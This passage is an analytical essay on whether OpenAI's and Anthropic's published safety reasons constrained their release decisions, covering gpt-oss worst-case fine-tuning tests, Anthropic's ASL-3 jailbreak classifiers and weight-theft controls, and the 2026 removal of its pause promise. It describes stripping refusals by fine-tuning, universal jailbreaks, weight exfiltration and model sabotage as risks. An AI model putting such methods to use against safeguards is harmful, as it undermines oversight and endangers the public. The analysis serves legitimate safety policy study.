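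This is hard to reconcile with the 2019 GPT-2 announcement, which Sutskever co-wrote and in which OpenAI cited safety as its reason for withholding a far weaker model. If safety justified withholding GPT-2, it should also have justified withholding GPT-4. Fortune (2023) reported that Sutskever told The Verge "We were wrong" about sharing research openly. He did not draw the other possible lesson, that the GPT-2 experiment had shown the early fears to be exaggerated. OpenAI did not explain in the technical report why the 2019 concern no longer decided the matter. That comes close to dropping a reason without comment, although Sutskever was candid about what had replaced it.

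OpenAI also planned to give further technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against scientific openness. It named no parties and no date, so the public had little way to check whether it did so.

The 2020 argument about misuse later gained some support. In March 2024 OpenAI (2024) told the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency, that it and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, the hackers could have run the models on their own machines, where OpenAI could not monitor them. OpenAI had predicted this advantage of an API, though it was not the main reason for keeping GPT-4 closed.

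### The gpt-oss models

OpenAI's attitude to open weights changed after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong and reportedly cheap open model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, Fortune (2025) reported. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing the strategy was not the company's highest priority. By spring OpenAI was planning an open-weight model.

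Altman postponed the release twice that summer. In June he said the researchers had done something unexpected that needed more time. In July he said OpenAI had to run further safety tests and review high-risk areas, because it could not take the weights back once they were released. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b on 5 August (Hugging Face, *Welcome GPT OSS, the new open-source model family from OpenAI!*, 2025).

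In 2024, OpenAI told the US agency that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover the ways a malicious user could modify the model, including by fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose). OpenAI repeated this passage in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) and carried out the recommended assessment.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers tested whether further training could bring gpt-oss-120b to the High capability threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. They played the part of a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, without much loss of ability. They then trained it separately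 for biology and for hacking. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats.

For biology, they taught the model to search the web and trained it on specialist material, including laboratory protocols in which it had to find errors inserted by another model. The trained model beat the expert baseline on written questions about making biological threats but fell short of experts at debugging protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, an OpenAI model rated below High, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On separate tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than a DeepSeek model with web access.

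The hacking results were weaker. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden string. On professional-level challenges it improved only slightly, within the margin of error, and still scored below o3. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures came from poor general skills, such as bad time management and giving up too early.

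OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded the model did not reach High in either area. OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what attackers could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open model scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. They wrote that their findings contributed to the decision to publish.

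*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* acknowledges several limits of its test. The training data was fairly small, the tools were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before training. These limits could make gpt-oss look safer than it is. The researchers also did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably understated what attackers could already do and overstated the risk that gpt-oss adds. The comparison with o3 puts gpt-oss below OpenAI's High capability threshold but does not show by how much. OpenAI had already begun to treat a newer model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

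This was a much harder test than anything OpenAI did for GPT-2, and it addressed the main danger of open weights, which is that other people can modify the model to do harm. The test followed from a standard OpenAI had published more than a year before, so earlier reasoning shaped at least how OpenAI checked the model. It is less certain that this reasoning could have prevented the release, because OpenAI had announced the model before finishing the tests.

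In October 2025, OpenAI published another pair of open-weight models, gpt-oss-safeguard, which it adapted from gpt-oss to classify content under a policy that the user writes. It has kept its leading models closed. When it introduced GPT-6 and its variants in the autumn of 2026, it offered them through ChatGPT and the API.

### Learning, or following the business

OpenAI's changes in release policy can be read as a sensible response to evidence. On this reading, it was cautious about GPT-2 because nobody knew what would happen, relaxed when little did, kept control of stronger models, and returned to open weights once it could test the worst case. OpenAI also made the safety argument before it had anything to sell, so it did not invent the argument to protect its API revenue. In a 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Elon Musk, then a co-founder, that it would make sense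 to be less open as the company got closer to building AI. The company's 2018 charter predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its publishing.

The argument that OpenAI's stated reasons followed its commercial interests rests on timing. OpenAI closed its models when it began to sell access to them, closed them further when it faced competitors, and opened some again after DeepSeek won attention with a free model. The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, argued in 2023 that GPT-4's secrecy was mainly commercial, and Sutskever's statements support that. Naveen Rao, an executive at the software company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) that the open weights planned in 2025 would give OpenAI a presence among customers, such as financial companies, that don't want their data to leave their own systems. Even in the 2016 email, Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy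 for the time being "for recruitment purposes", according to the fuller text quoted by VentureBeat.

Both accounts fit because they explain different things. Business reasons better explain why OpenAI changed direction when it did. No new safety finding prompted Altman's remark about history, and OpenAI ran the gpt-oss tests after it had decided to make an open model. Safety reasons better explain how it carried out its decisions, including the nine months of staged release, the screening of API customers and the fine-tuning test. Those measures took time and money, and a company that cared only about appearances could have done less.

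These seven years include no case in which safety and commercial interest clearly conflicted and OpenAI had to give up something large. OpenAI had no product to lose with GPT-2. Keeping the weights of GPT-3 and GPT-4 served both safety and commercial interest. The safety tests for gpt-oss delayed its release briefly at most, and then supported it.

OpenAI may soon face a harder decision about releasing weights. Wallace and colleagues warned in 2025 that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and that developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from retraining a model for harm. They also warned against judging a model only by what it adds to others already available, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level of capability. By September 2026 OpenAI had a closed model at the Critical level for cybersecurity.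 Its 2025 reasoning counts against publishing the weights of a model that its own tests rate High. Its 2024 statement is more permissive, because OpenAI suggested there that society could reduce the risk of a dangerous open model by strengthening its defences, for example by giving operators of critical infrastructure early access.

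## Anthropic's stricter safeguards of May 2025

On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against misuse and theft than it had used for any earlier model. Since 2023, its published policy had called for such protections once a model might give serious help to people trying to build weapons of mass destruction. The protections took work across the company to put in place and sometimes blocked paying customers' legitimate requests. The case is therefore a better test of whether published rationales constrain developers than OpenAI's decisions about model weights, in which safety and commercial interest seldom conflicted. But Anthropic also rewrote parts of the requirement before it applied, most recently eight days before the launch.

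### The safety levels

The 2023 policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. ASL-1 covered systems that clearly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time, which might give information about biological weapons, but not reliably enough to be useful. A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it showed an early ability to copy itself and operate without human help. Anthropic expected the ASL-3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two.

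In October 2024 Anthropic separated model abilities from safeguards, and "ASL-3" came to mean only the safeguards. The ability threshold that mattered for Opus 4 is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain or make such weapons and use them. This help is measured against what the same people could achieve using the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year.

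One part of ASL-3 required Anthropic to show that its protections against misuse were "robust to persistent attempts to misuse the capability in question". Anthropic had to map the threats, build several layers of defence, have testers attack them, repair breaches quickly and monitor use. The other part required it to be highly protected against most attackers who might try to steal the model's weights, including criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate spies and its own employees. The standard did not cover government hackers who specifically targeted Anthropic.

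### Why Anthropic activated ASL-3

Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without finding that the model had crossed the threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Opus 4 had clearly outperformed its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7, so Anthropic "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard". Opus 4 did better on tasks about acquiring viruses and behaved more worryingly in sessions with expert testers. Some outside testers reported that its performance was different in kind from that of any other model they had tried. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under ASL-2 because it had improved much less.

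Anthropic called the step precautionary and said in its announcement that the policy allowed it to apply a higher standard than it was sure it needed. In fact, the policy required Anthropic to act as though a model had crossed a threshold unless the company could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Once Anthropic admitted that it was in doubt, it had to apply the stronger safeguards. This rule reduces the incentive to delay an awkward finding, because the obligation applies even without one.

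Anthropic still decided for itself whether it was in doubt. It had also chosen to prepare the safeguards soon after launching Sonnet 3.7, before it knew whether the next model would need them, so by May it could admit doubt without delaying Opus 4 for long.

### What the company built

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for four layers of protection against misuse: controls on who gets which level of access, classifiers that screen conversations as they happen, slower classifiers that review them afterwards, and a procedure for responding to successful attacks. All four were in place in some form when Opus 4 launched.

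The main layer is the Constitutional Classifiers, separate language models that read users' messages and Claude's answers and can stop an answer before it is complete. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers to tell them apart. The classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing requests that reliably get past a model's protections on many questions. Experts had told Anthropic that an attacker would need help over a long series of exchanges, so the classifiers are not meant to block single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. At first they covered only biological weapons, although the threshold also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

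Anthropic paid outside testers to attack the system before launch. They and other testers found a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic said it had identified fixes for them. When someone discovers a new jailbreak, the company generates many variations of it and retrains the classifiers on them.

The protections against theft included more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs access to the model weights must use a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's approval. Company computers run only approved software. The most unusual measure, which Anthropic described as preliminary, limits how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are very large, a thief would have to move them slowly or risk setting off an alarm. Anthropic had anticipated in its policy that 5% to 10% of employees would need to work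 on security, and it reported 5.2%. A year earlier it had put the share at around 8%.

Holden Karnofsky, who began advising on the policy about a year after its adoption and joined the company full-time in January 2025, believes Anthropic would not have achieved this much resistance to jailbreaks without something much like the policy. By his account, researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because of it. The work also depended on people who had other priorities. Engineers had to build the classifiers into products and keep them cheap to run, other staff had to deal with customers whose legitimate requests were blocked, and partners that host Claude had to run the classifiers too. A public goal backed by the leadership made it harder for any one team to neglect the work. In February 2026, Anthropic likewise wrote that it had developed the classifiers to comply with ASL-3.

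The policy came first, then the plan, then the classifiers, which fits this account. But models across the industry were becoming more capable in biology, and Anthropic might have built similar classifiers anyway, perhaps later or to a lower standard. OpenAI's decision to treat ChatGPT Agent as High in biology doesn't show whether Anthropic would have done so, because OpenAI was also acting under a published framework.

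The protections lasted, although Anthropic had reserved the right to return to ASL-2 if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. When Anthropic removed its promise to pause in February 2026, it kept the ASL-3 protections and said it had been improving them since their activation. In the July 2026 version of the policy, it promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers". It also promises protections at least that strong for a wider range of uses once models could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders can test the classifiers by trying to get past them, but they have to rely on Anthropic's own account for most of the rest, including how freely it exempts customers.

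### The safeguards report and later decisions

Alongside its general account of the activation, Anthropic published the *ASL-3 Deployment Safeguards Report*, which argues that its measures against misuse meet the standard. In the report, Anthropic says it is most concerned about jailbreaks that extract detailed and accurate answers to most questions in a dangerous field. Karnofsky, who worked on the report, says the company wanted to explain to its board and the public why it believed it complied. Collecting the evidence in one place also showed staff where the protections were weakest and which parts of the argument mattered most.

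Karnofsky writes that Anthropic has since had to decide many times whether to exempt a customer from the classifiers or change how they work. In those discussions, he says, people have often objected that the company would have to explain the change in the next update to the report. He thinks this discourages changes that would increase risk, while leaving the company free to make one when the business cost of refusing is too high.

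This is unusually direct evidence that a published reason can influence later decisions, and it fits Lerner and Tetlock's findings on accountability. But Karnofsky gives no example of a change that staff dropped for this reason, and a common objection may not often prevail. He also led the February 2026 rewrite of the policy, which relies more on published explanations and less on firm commitments, so he has an interest in believing that explanations work.

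His account isn't simply promotional, since he is unsure that the protection against jailbreaks was worth the effort and says the policy never made people sacrifice every other goal to safety. His testimony makes it likely that Anthropic staff considered the report when making decisions. To learn how often it changed those decisions, outsiders would need a list of the changes staff proposed and the outcome of each.

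### How the standard changed before it applied

The ASL-3 standard that Anthropic activated was weaker in several respects than the one it had first published.

| Subject | Earlier wording | Wording when Opus 4 launched | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | No release until thorough testing "finds no risk of catastrophe" | Attackers highly unlikely to get seriously useful information consistently | October 2024 |
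| Theft by governments | Not possible without significant expense | Hackers who specifically target Anthropic are out of scope | October 2024 |
| Theft by insiders | Only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state are out of scope | Any insider who has, or can request, access to systems that process weights is out of scope | May 2025 |
| The next level | Define tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model | Reconsider all thresholds when moving to stronger safeguards | March 2025 |

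Some of this was reasonable. Testing cannot show that there is "no risk", and a literal reading of that phrase might have blocked Opus 4, since testers found jailbreaks.

The timing of the change on insiders makes it harder to defend. It took effect on 14 May 2025, and Anthropic called it "a minor revision" to a footnote. The policy still covered theft by employees, but the footnote now limited this to employees without access to the systems that process model weights, who are the least able to steal them.

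Anthropic argued that the dangers the standard was meant to address did not depend much on insiders. For weapons, it worried about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak than from theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so insiders added little to the risk. The other threshold that required ASL-3 security concerned models that could do a junior AI researcher's job, and there Anthropic mainly feared sabotage by the model itself.

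The argument about weapons is partly convincing but incomplete. Outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that doesn't guard against its most privileged employees may also be less safe from the criminals it promises to stop. Someone might also steal the weights for commercial reasons and then lose control of them. The same standard had to suffice until a model reached the next threshold, and by then the weights could be far more dangerous. Anthropic did not say how many employees the exclusion covered.

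If Anthropic's security already met the old wording, it had little reason to change that wording a week before launch. The timing is suspicious but doesn't prove that the company would have been in breach. Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too burdensome to keep, or noticed late that it had promised more than it intended. Its launch announcement said it would continue to improve several things, including defences against "more sophisticated insider threats".

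Karnofsky says some staff thought ASL-3 meant that even a skilled engineer with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, a standard he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it meant something less demanding, which he believes Anthropic probably met even without its limits on outgoing data. The May revision adopted the less demanding reading. The policy had still spurred the company to spend more on security, though Karnofsky worries that the focus on a few prominent measures drew effort away from routine ones. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, but it made the change just as the old wording was about to restrict the company.

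Six months later, the footnote mattered in a dispute. Habryka (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that Claude's weights sit in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Under the standard, Anthropic had promised protection from corporate espionage teams, yet an executive at one of these companies could give such a team physical access to the machines. Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in every cloud environment. Karnofsky replied that this threat was out of scope, because people with authorised access at partner companies counted as insiders, and the May revision had excluded sophisticated insiders.

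Habryka answered that everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. He did not think the underlying choice was especially reckless, and put the chance that any of the three companies would attempt such a theft within a year at about 6%. Karnofsky stood by his reading but was not certain of it, and said he would push for clearer wording. The July 2026 policy is no clearer on this point. In summarizing the ASL-3 protections it will maintain, Anthropic describes the security measures only as "a number of noteworthy security controls".

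### The promise to define ASL-4

In 2023 Anthropic also promised always to plan one level ahead. The policy contained two versions of this promise. Anthropic committed "to define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3", and elsewhere to define tests for ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. The aim was to prevent the company from building a model it had no rules for.

Anthropic dropped the promise on 31 March 2025, about seven weeks before it activated ASL-3. It wrote in the policy's changelog that dangerous abilities do not naturally fall into matching levels, so planning level by level would add needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. On its public web page about the policy's history, Anthropic mentioned the new promise but not that it had dropped the old one. Opus 4's training data ran to March 2025, so Anthropic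 was probably still training the model when it dropped the promise.

At launch, the policy described abilities that would call for ASL-4, such as giving substantial help to a government's weapons programme, but left the ASL-4 safeguards to "a future update". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025), published the same day, pointed out this omission. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was "outdated", and Anthropic later added that its current policy did define the thresholds for ASL-4.

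That answers only part of the promise. Under a footnote in the 2023 policy, an ASL refers mainly to a set of safety measures. Anthropic had not defined any for ASL-4. It has a better case on the narrower version of the promise, which concerned only tests, because it tested Opus 4 and concluded that the model did not need ASL-4. But the 2023 policy called for Anthropic to define those tests before training the model, and the published policy at launch did not contain them. Anthropic did not keep the promise as written. It revised the promise openly, though not prominently, shortly before it would have had to show compliance.

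Anthropic never supplied the missing safeguards. In February 2026 it acknowledged that its higher levels were still "largely undefined", and its new policy no longer listed controls for future levels. The company said it could have defined ASL-4 in a way that made compliance easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

### What Anthropic later learned about the risk

Further testing did not resolve the doubt that led Anthropic to activate ASL-3. By February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company also supported a large trial in a physical laboratory, which Karnofsky describes as randomised and well funded. Anthropic called the results "ambiguous", partly because such studies take so long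 that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Karnofsky wrote that more than nine months after the activation, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

The protections may therefore have been unnecessary for Opus 4. Anthropic applied them because its policy required it to show that a model was safe enough to go without them. If the policy had required evidence of danger instead, Anthropic would not have had to activate ASL-3 in May 2025, or even nine months later. Anthropic had also hoped to use its thresholds to persuade governments and other companies to act, but it persuaded few of them because the evidence remained inconclusive.

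A release schedule can also leave too little time for the slow studies that might settle such questions. Parv Mahajan, commenting online on the system card for a later model, Claude Opus 5, noted that the model matched or beat Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on nearly every automated test of chemical and biological knowledge. Anthropic had not had time to study how much Opus 5 helped real people, but still judged it probably less dangerous than Mythos 5, partly because it was weaker overall. Mahajan agreed with the conclusion but called the reasoning deeply flawed. When a developer has to decide before such studies are done, it relies more on its own judgement, which makes it easier to reach a conclusion that suits the launch.

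## Anthropic's promise to pause, and its removal in February 2026

The ASL-3 safeguards were part of a larger scheme, in which Anthropic also promised to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place for a more capable model, and to wait until it could. It removed that promise on 24 February 2026, before reaching the levels at which the promise would have been hardest to keep. Nine months later it delayed its next model, although its policy no longer required it to.

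### What the promise said

Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic had to pause scaling up its models, or delay releasing them, whenever it could not meet the safety requirements for the level they had reached. Anthropic opened the October 2024 version by calling the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic kept that sentence in the May 2025 version, the last before the rewrite.

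The promise always had an escape clause, which grew, according to Williams and Freund. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped them, and AI would help with the defence. In the second version Anthropic said it might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of its thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then also invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

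The 2023 clause would have applied only in something close to a war, but an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards could trigger the 2024 clause. So from October 2024 the promise depended on what rivals did, a condition stated only in a footnote.

METR had suggested clauses of this kind when it proposed such policies in 2023. To make them embarrassing to use, it said that a company invoking one should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was doing so, and that its continued development was no longer safe.

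| | 2023 | October 2024 to early 2026 | From February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If required safeguards are not ready | Pause | Pause | No stated duty to pause |
| Exception | Extreme emergency, such as a reckless bad actor | A rival passes a threshold without equivalent safeguards | None needed |
| Starting point | Strong safeguards | Strong safeguards, which Anthropic may lower if rivals lack them | Existing safeguards, which Anthropic will strengthen if rivals do or if it has a clear lead |

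Some of Anthropic's staff presented the policy as a kind of pause. In October 2023, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the company, defended Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs) in an essay titled "RSPs are pauses done right". He argued that, unlike a general call for a pause, an RSP spells out when a developer has to stop and what would let it start again.

Karnofsky, who worked with METR on the original idea, says, however, that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal. He and METR wanted companies to work urgently on safeguards, try out practices that regulators could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. But he accepts that people could easily think Anthropic had bound itself to pause even if other companies did not, and he holds the company responsible for that impression. Williams and Freund likewise write that Anthropic gave the impression of a binding promise and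 failed to correct it, though they add that people still disagree about how strong the promise was.

### What version 3.0 removed, kept and added

Version 3.0 turned several of Anthropic's former obligations into recommendations for the whole industry, which the company does not promise to follow alone.

The clearest example is security against the theft of model weights, which RAND, an American research organisation, grades on a five-level scale. Level 4 would stop most attacks by governments. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy implied roughly this standard for future models, but version 3.0 includes it only among its recommendations to the industry. Anthropic also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from its risk categories, along with a reference to hacking, which it had been assessing without a formal threshold. It did not explain either change.

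Anthropic kept its existing protections. It also kept an anonymous channel for staff to report violations, a yearly third-party check on whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, and the Responsible Scaling Officer.

The additions include the Risk Reports, a list of safety goals called the Frontier Safety Roadmap, and a risk category for sabotage by Anthropic's own models. Anthropic also promised a significant effort to match any competitor's safeguards if it has strong evidence that they are more effective, provided the cost is comparable. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by arguing that its models add little to the danger other companies already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report containing that argument.

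The rewrite changed what Anthropic would have to do if a stronger model arrived before the stronger safeguards were ready. It did not lower any safeguards on the day it took effect.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main stated reason is a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can get the result that all of them would prefer. It argues that the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If one stopped to build safeguards while the others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic concluded that it could not commit to the industry-wide standards "unilaterally and unconditionally".

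In its announcement, Anthropic also cites as reasons the unclear test results that followed the ASL-3 activation and governments' turn towards competitiveness and growth. It argues, too, that some future safeguards may be impossible for a single company. RAND describes its Level 5, which would protect against the world's most capable attackers, as "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it will require help from national security agencies.

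Some of these reasons support the change better than others. Anthropic already knew about the collective action problem, since the 2024 escape clause allowed for rivals with weaker safeguards. The unclear tests explain why the thresholds failed to alarm governments, but a company unsure whether its model is dangerous could still wait. The argument about impossible safeguards is stronger, because the old policy had no exception for a protection nobody knew how to build. Taken literally, it might have required Anthropic to stop for years, whatever its competitors were doing.

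Karnofsky also argues that the promise affected the company's own judgement. Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next major thresholds within two years. People understood the policy to require protection against state-backed attackers at that point, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time except by pausing, perhaps for years, or by restricting the models so heavily that the effect would be similar. A finding that a model had crossed one of these thresholds could therefore do the company extreme damage, and he thought it would bring the public little benefit. As a result, he writes, there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the relevant abilities and that safeguards were on track.

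He does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable findings. Outsiders cannot confirm that, but his account of the pressure is credible because an employee has little to gain by telling the public that his company's risk assessments were under pressure. His account is also a reason for some caution about Anthropic's findings from that period. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that crossing it was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like.

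Karnofsky says the promise also stopped motivating people. Work towards ASL-3 had been urgent because the target was difficult but within reach. For ASL-4, staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. He compares this to a five-kilometre run, in which someone trying to beat a personal best will finish faster than someone trying to beat the world record.

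If he is right, a promise can be too demanding to constrain anyone. It attaches such serious consequences to an honest finding of danger that the company has a reason to avoid making one, and it sets a standard so far out of reach that nobody organises their work around it. Removing the promise weakens the incentive to avoid such findings but cannot end it, because a company that publicly reports that its own models are dangerous still has to face customers, investors and regulators.

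Karnofsky and the company also differ on what prompted the change. Anthropic stresses the political climate and the ambiguous evidence. Karnofsky says that the poor prospects for regulation were not new, and that for him the rewrite was first of all about correcting design flaws. He explains the difference by saying that people inside the company had understood the policy's goals differently from the start. He believes both accounts are honest. They may well be, but then the published explanation gives only some of the reasons people had for the change, and an outsider who used it to predict Anthropic's next revision would be working from an incomplete list.

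### The case against the change

A promise is useful mainly when the person who made it no longer wants to keep it. If Anthropic may withdraw a commitment once it thinks keeping it would be unwise, critics can fairly say that it made a forecast about its own behaviour rather than a promise. The wording suggested more than a forecast, since "public commitment" appeared in the opening sentence and the exception in a footnote.

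People had reason to rely on the promise to pause, including employees who joined partly because of Anthropic's reputation for caution. Anthropic's chief executive writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company has recruited thousands of candidates, and that many came because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. He does not say how many recruits had the promise to pause in mind. But a company that uses its safety practices to attract staff can't easily claim that nobody should have counted on them. Other developers also modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and legislators drew on those frameworks when they wrote laws.

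The timing strengthens the complaint. Karnofsky began pushing for the new approach in February 2025. Anthropic published two more versions of the old policy that spring, and the second, in May, still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. For about a year, the public was reading a promise that the person working most closely on the policy wanted to withdraw, although Anthropic had not yet decided to change course in May and a company can't announce every internal argument.

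Karnofsky replies that the change took a year of effort, so "we can revise anytime" does not describe what happened. He would like future changes to be somewhat easier, though not effortless. He argues that people should judge a revision on its merits rather than treat the existing policy as sacred, because a binding commitment about a fast-moving technology can force a company to do something that no longer helps safety. He thinks it should be hard to change good policies for bad reasons, but that critics have come close to making it hard to change any policy for any reason. He says he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version if he had known how firmly people would hold Anthropic to it.

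His point about friction is a real answer to the charge that Anthropic can revise at will, but less of an answer to the people who relied on the promise. The friction was internal, and people outside the company had no part in it and no warning before Anthropic published the result.

He also defends the decision itself. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a company that paused alone to look alarmist and its competitors to find it easier to raise money and hire. He compares the situation to a game in which the player who is ahead can most credibly offer a draw. He does not rule out a future pause, and has written a private document about the circumstances that would call for one, but he has little confidence that anyone could turn those circumstances into a reliable rule. He does not believe that any frontier company would slow down significantly because of a policy like this.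 If he is right, the old promise was misleading while it lasted, and he thinks regulators are better off knowing that they cannot leave the matter to companies.

Critics can accept all of this about pausing and still object to the conclusion. One online commenter had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more troubled by Karnofsky's attitude to regulation, which the commenter saw as avoiding responsibility. Williams and Freund make a related point more calmly. They argue that if the core problem is that no company can act alone, then by its own logic Anthropic should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone. In early 2026, they thought it was not doing enough.

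Their verdict is mixed. They began with a rather negative view and became more positive as they studied the policy. They think Anthropic had three choices: keep the promise and pause, keep it and use the escape clause, or drop it and explain why. Using the clause would have given the company an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the last choice because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not follow.

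They also see drawbacks in removing the promise. A pause would have shown the world that Anthropic considered the danger serious, and might have moved governments to act. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and then justifies a release won't have the same effect. Other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adopting Anthropic's new reporting. Anthropic could also have made more promises that did not depend on its rivals, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals, or board approval before it releases any model above a certain level of ability.

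That last criticism seems the most useful. Even if a company cannot pause alone for years, it may still be able to make a promise that requires sacrifice. For example, it could promise a short delay of fixed length, which is less than an indefinite pause but more than a list of goals.

### Whether the old escape clause covered the change

The 2024 clause probably did not apply, and Anthropic did not claim that it did. It applied only if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic was preparing for a situation it feared and considered likely, in which one developer pauses while less careful ones move ahead, but it wrote that "this situation has not yet arisen".

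The clause allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards in response to a particular rival, but it did not provide for deleting the duty to have them. Several competitors had powerful models by early 2026, and Anthropic might have invoked the clause by arguing that one of them had crossed a threshold with weaker protections. Anthropic relied instead on its general power to amend the policy, which it had always reserved.

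To use the clause, Anthropic would have had to identify a specific competitor and a specific threshold, and press the US government for regulation. It avoided having to make that case by amending the policy. Karnofsky considered waiting until the clause applied but decided against it. He expected that nobody would be alarmed when Anthropic used it, and that other developers would learn they could scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He also thought a last-minute change would look worse than a principled one, and that the last minute might come fairly soon.

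He has a point about timing. A late revision can look bad, as when Anthropic changed the footnote about insiders eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. The company revised its promise to pause before any finding had required it to pause, and it published its reasons at length. By the labels used here, it openly revised the promise. But it did so because it expected the promise to bind, so the revision removed a constraint before anyone could observe whether the company would have obeyed it.

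The new policy keeps part of the old clause. If Anthropic goes ahead with a system it considers highly dangerous, it must explain in a Risk Report how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors, and what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation.

### The Roadmap

The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to provide the motivation that the promise once did. It sets goals for security, alignment (making models behave as their developers intend), safeguards against misuse, and policy. Anthropic calls the goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades its own progress toward them.

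Anthropic's early goals varied in difficulty. It planned to launch "moonshot" research projects on unconventional forms of security. It also wanted to develop a way of attacking its own safeguards that would find more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It planned to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats from employees or the models themselves. It also intended to propose a "regulatory ladder" of rules that become stricter as risk grows.

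Under the policy, every full-time employee, the board and the Trust can read the Roadmap, and the public gets a redacted version. Anthropic may change the goals, but says it will strive not to make them less ambitious simply because it has failed to reach them. It keeps past Roadmaps online, so outsiders can check whether it has done this.

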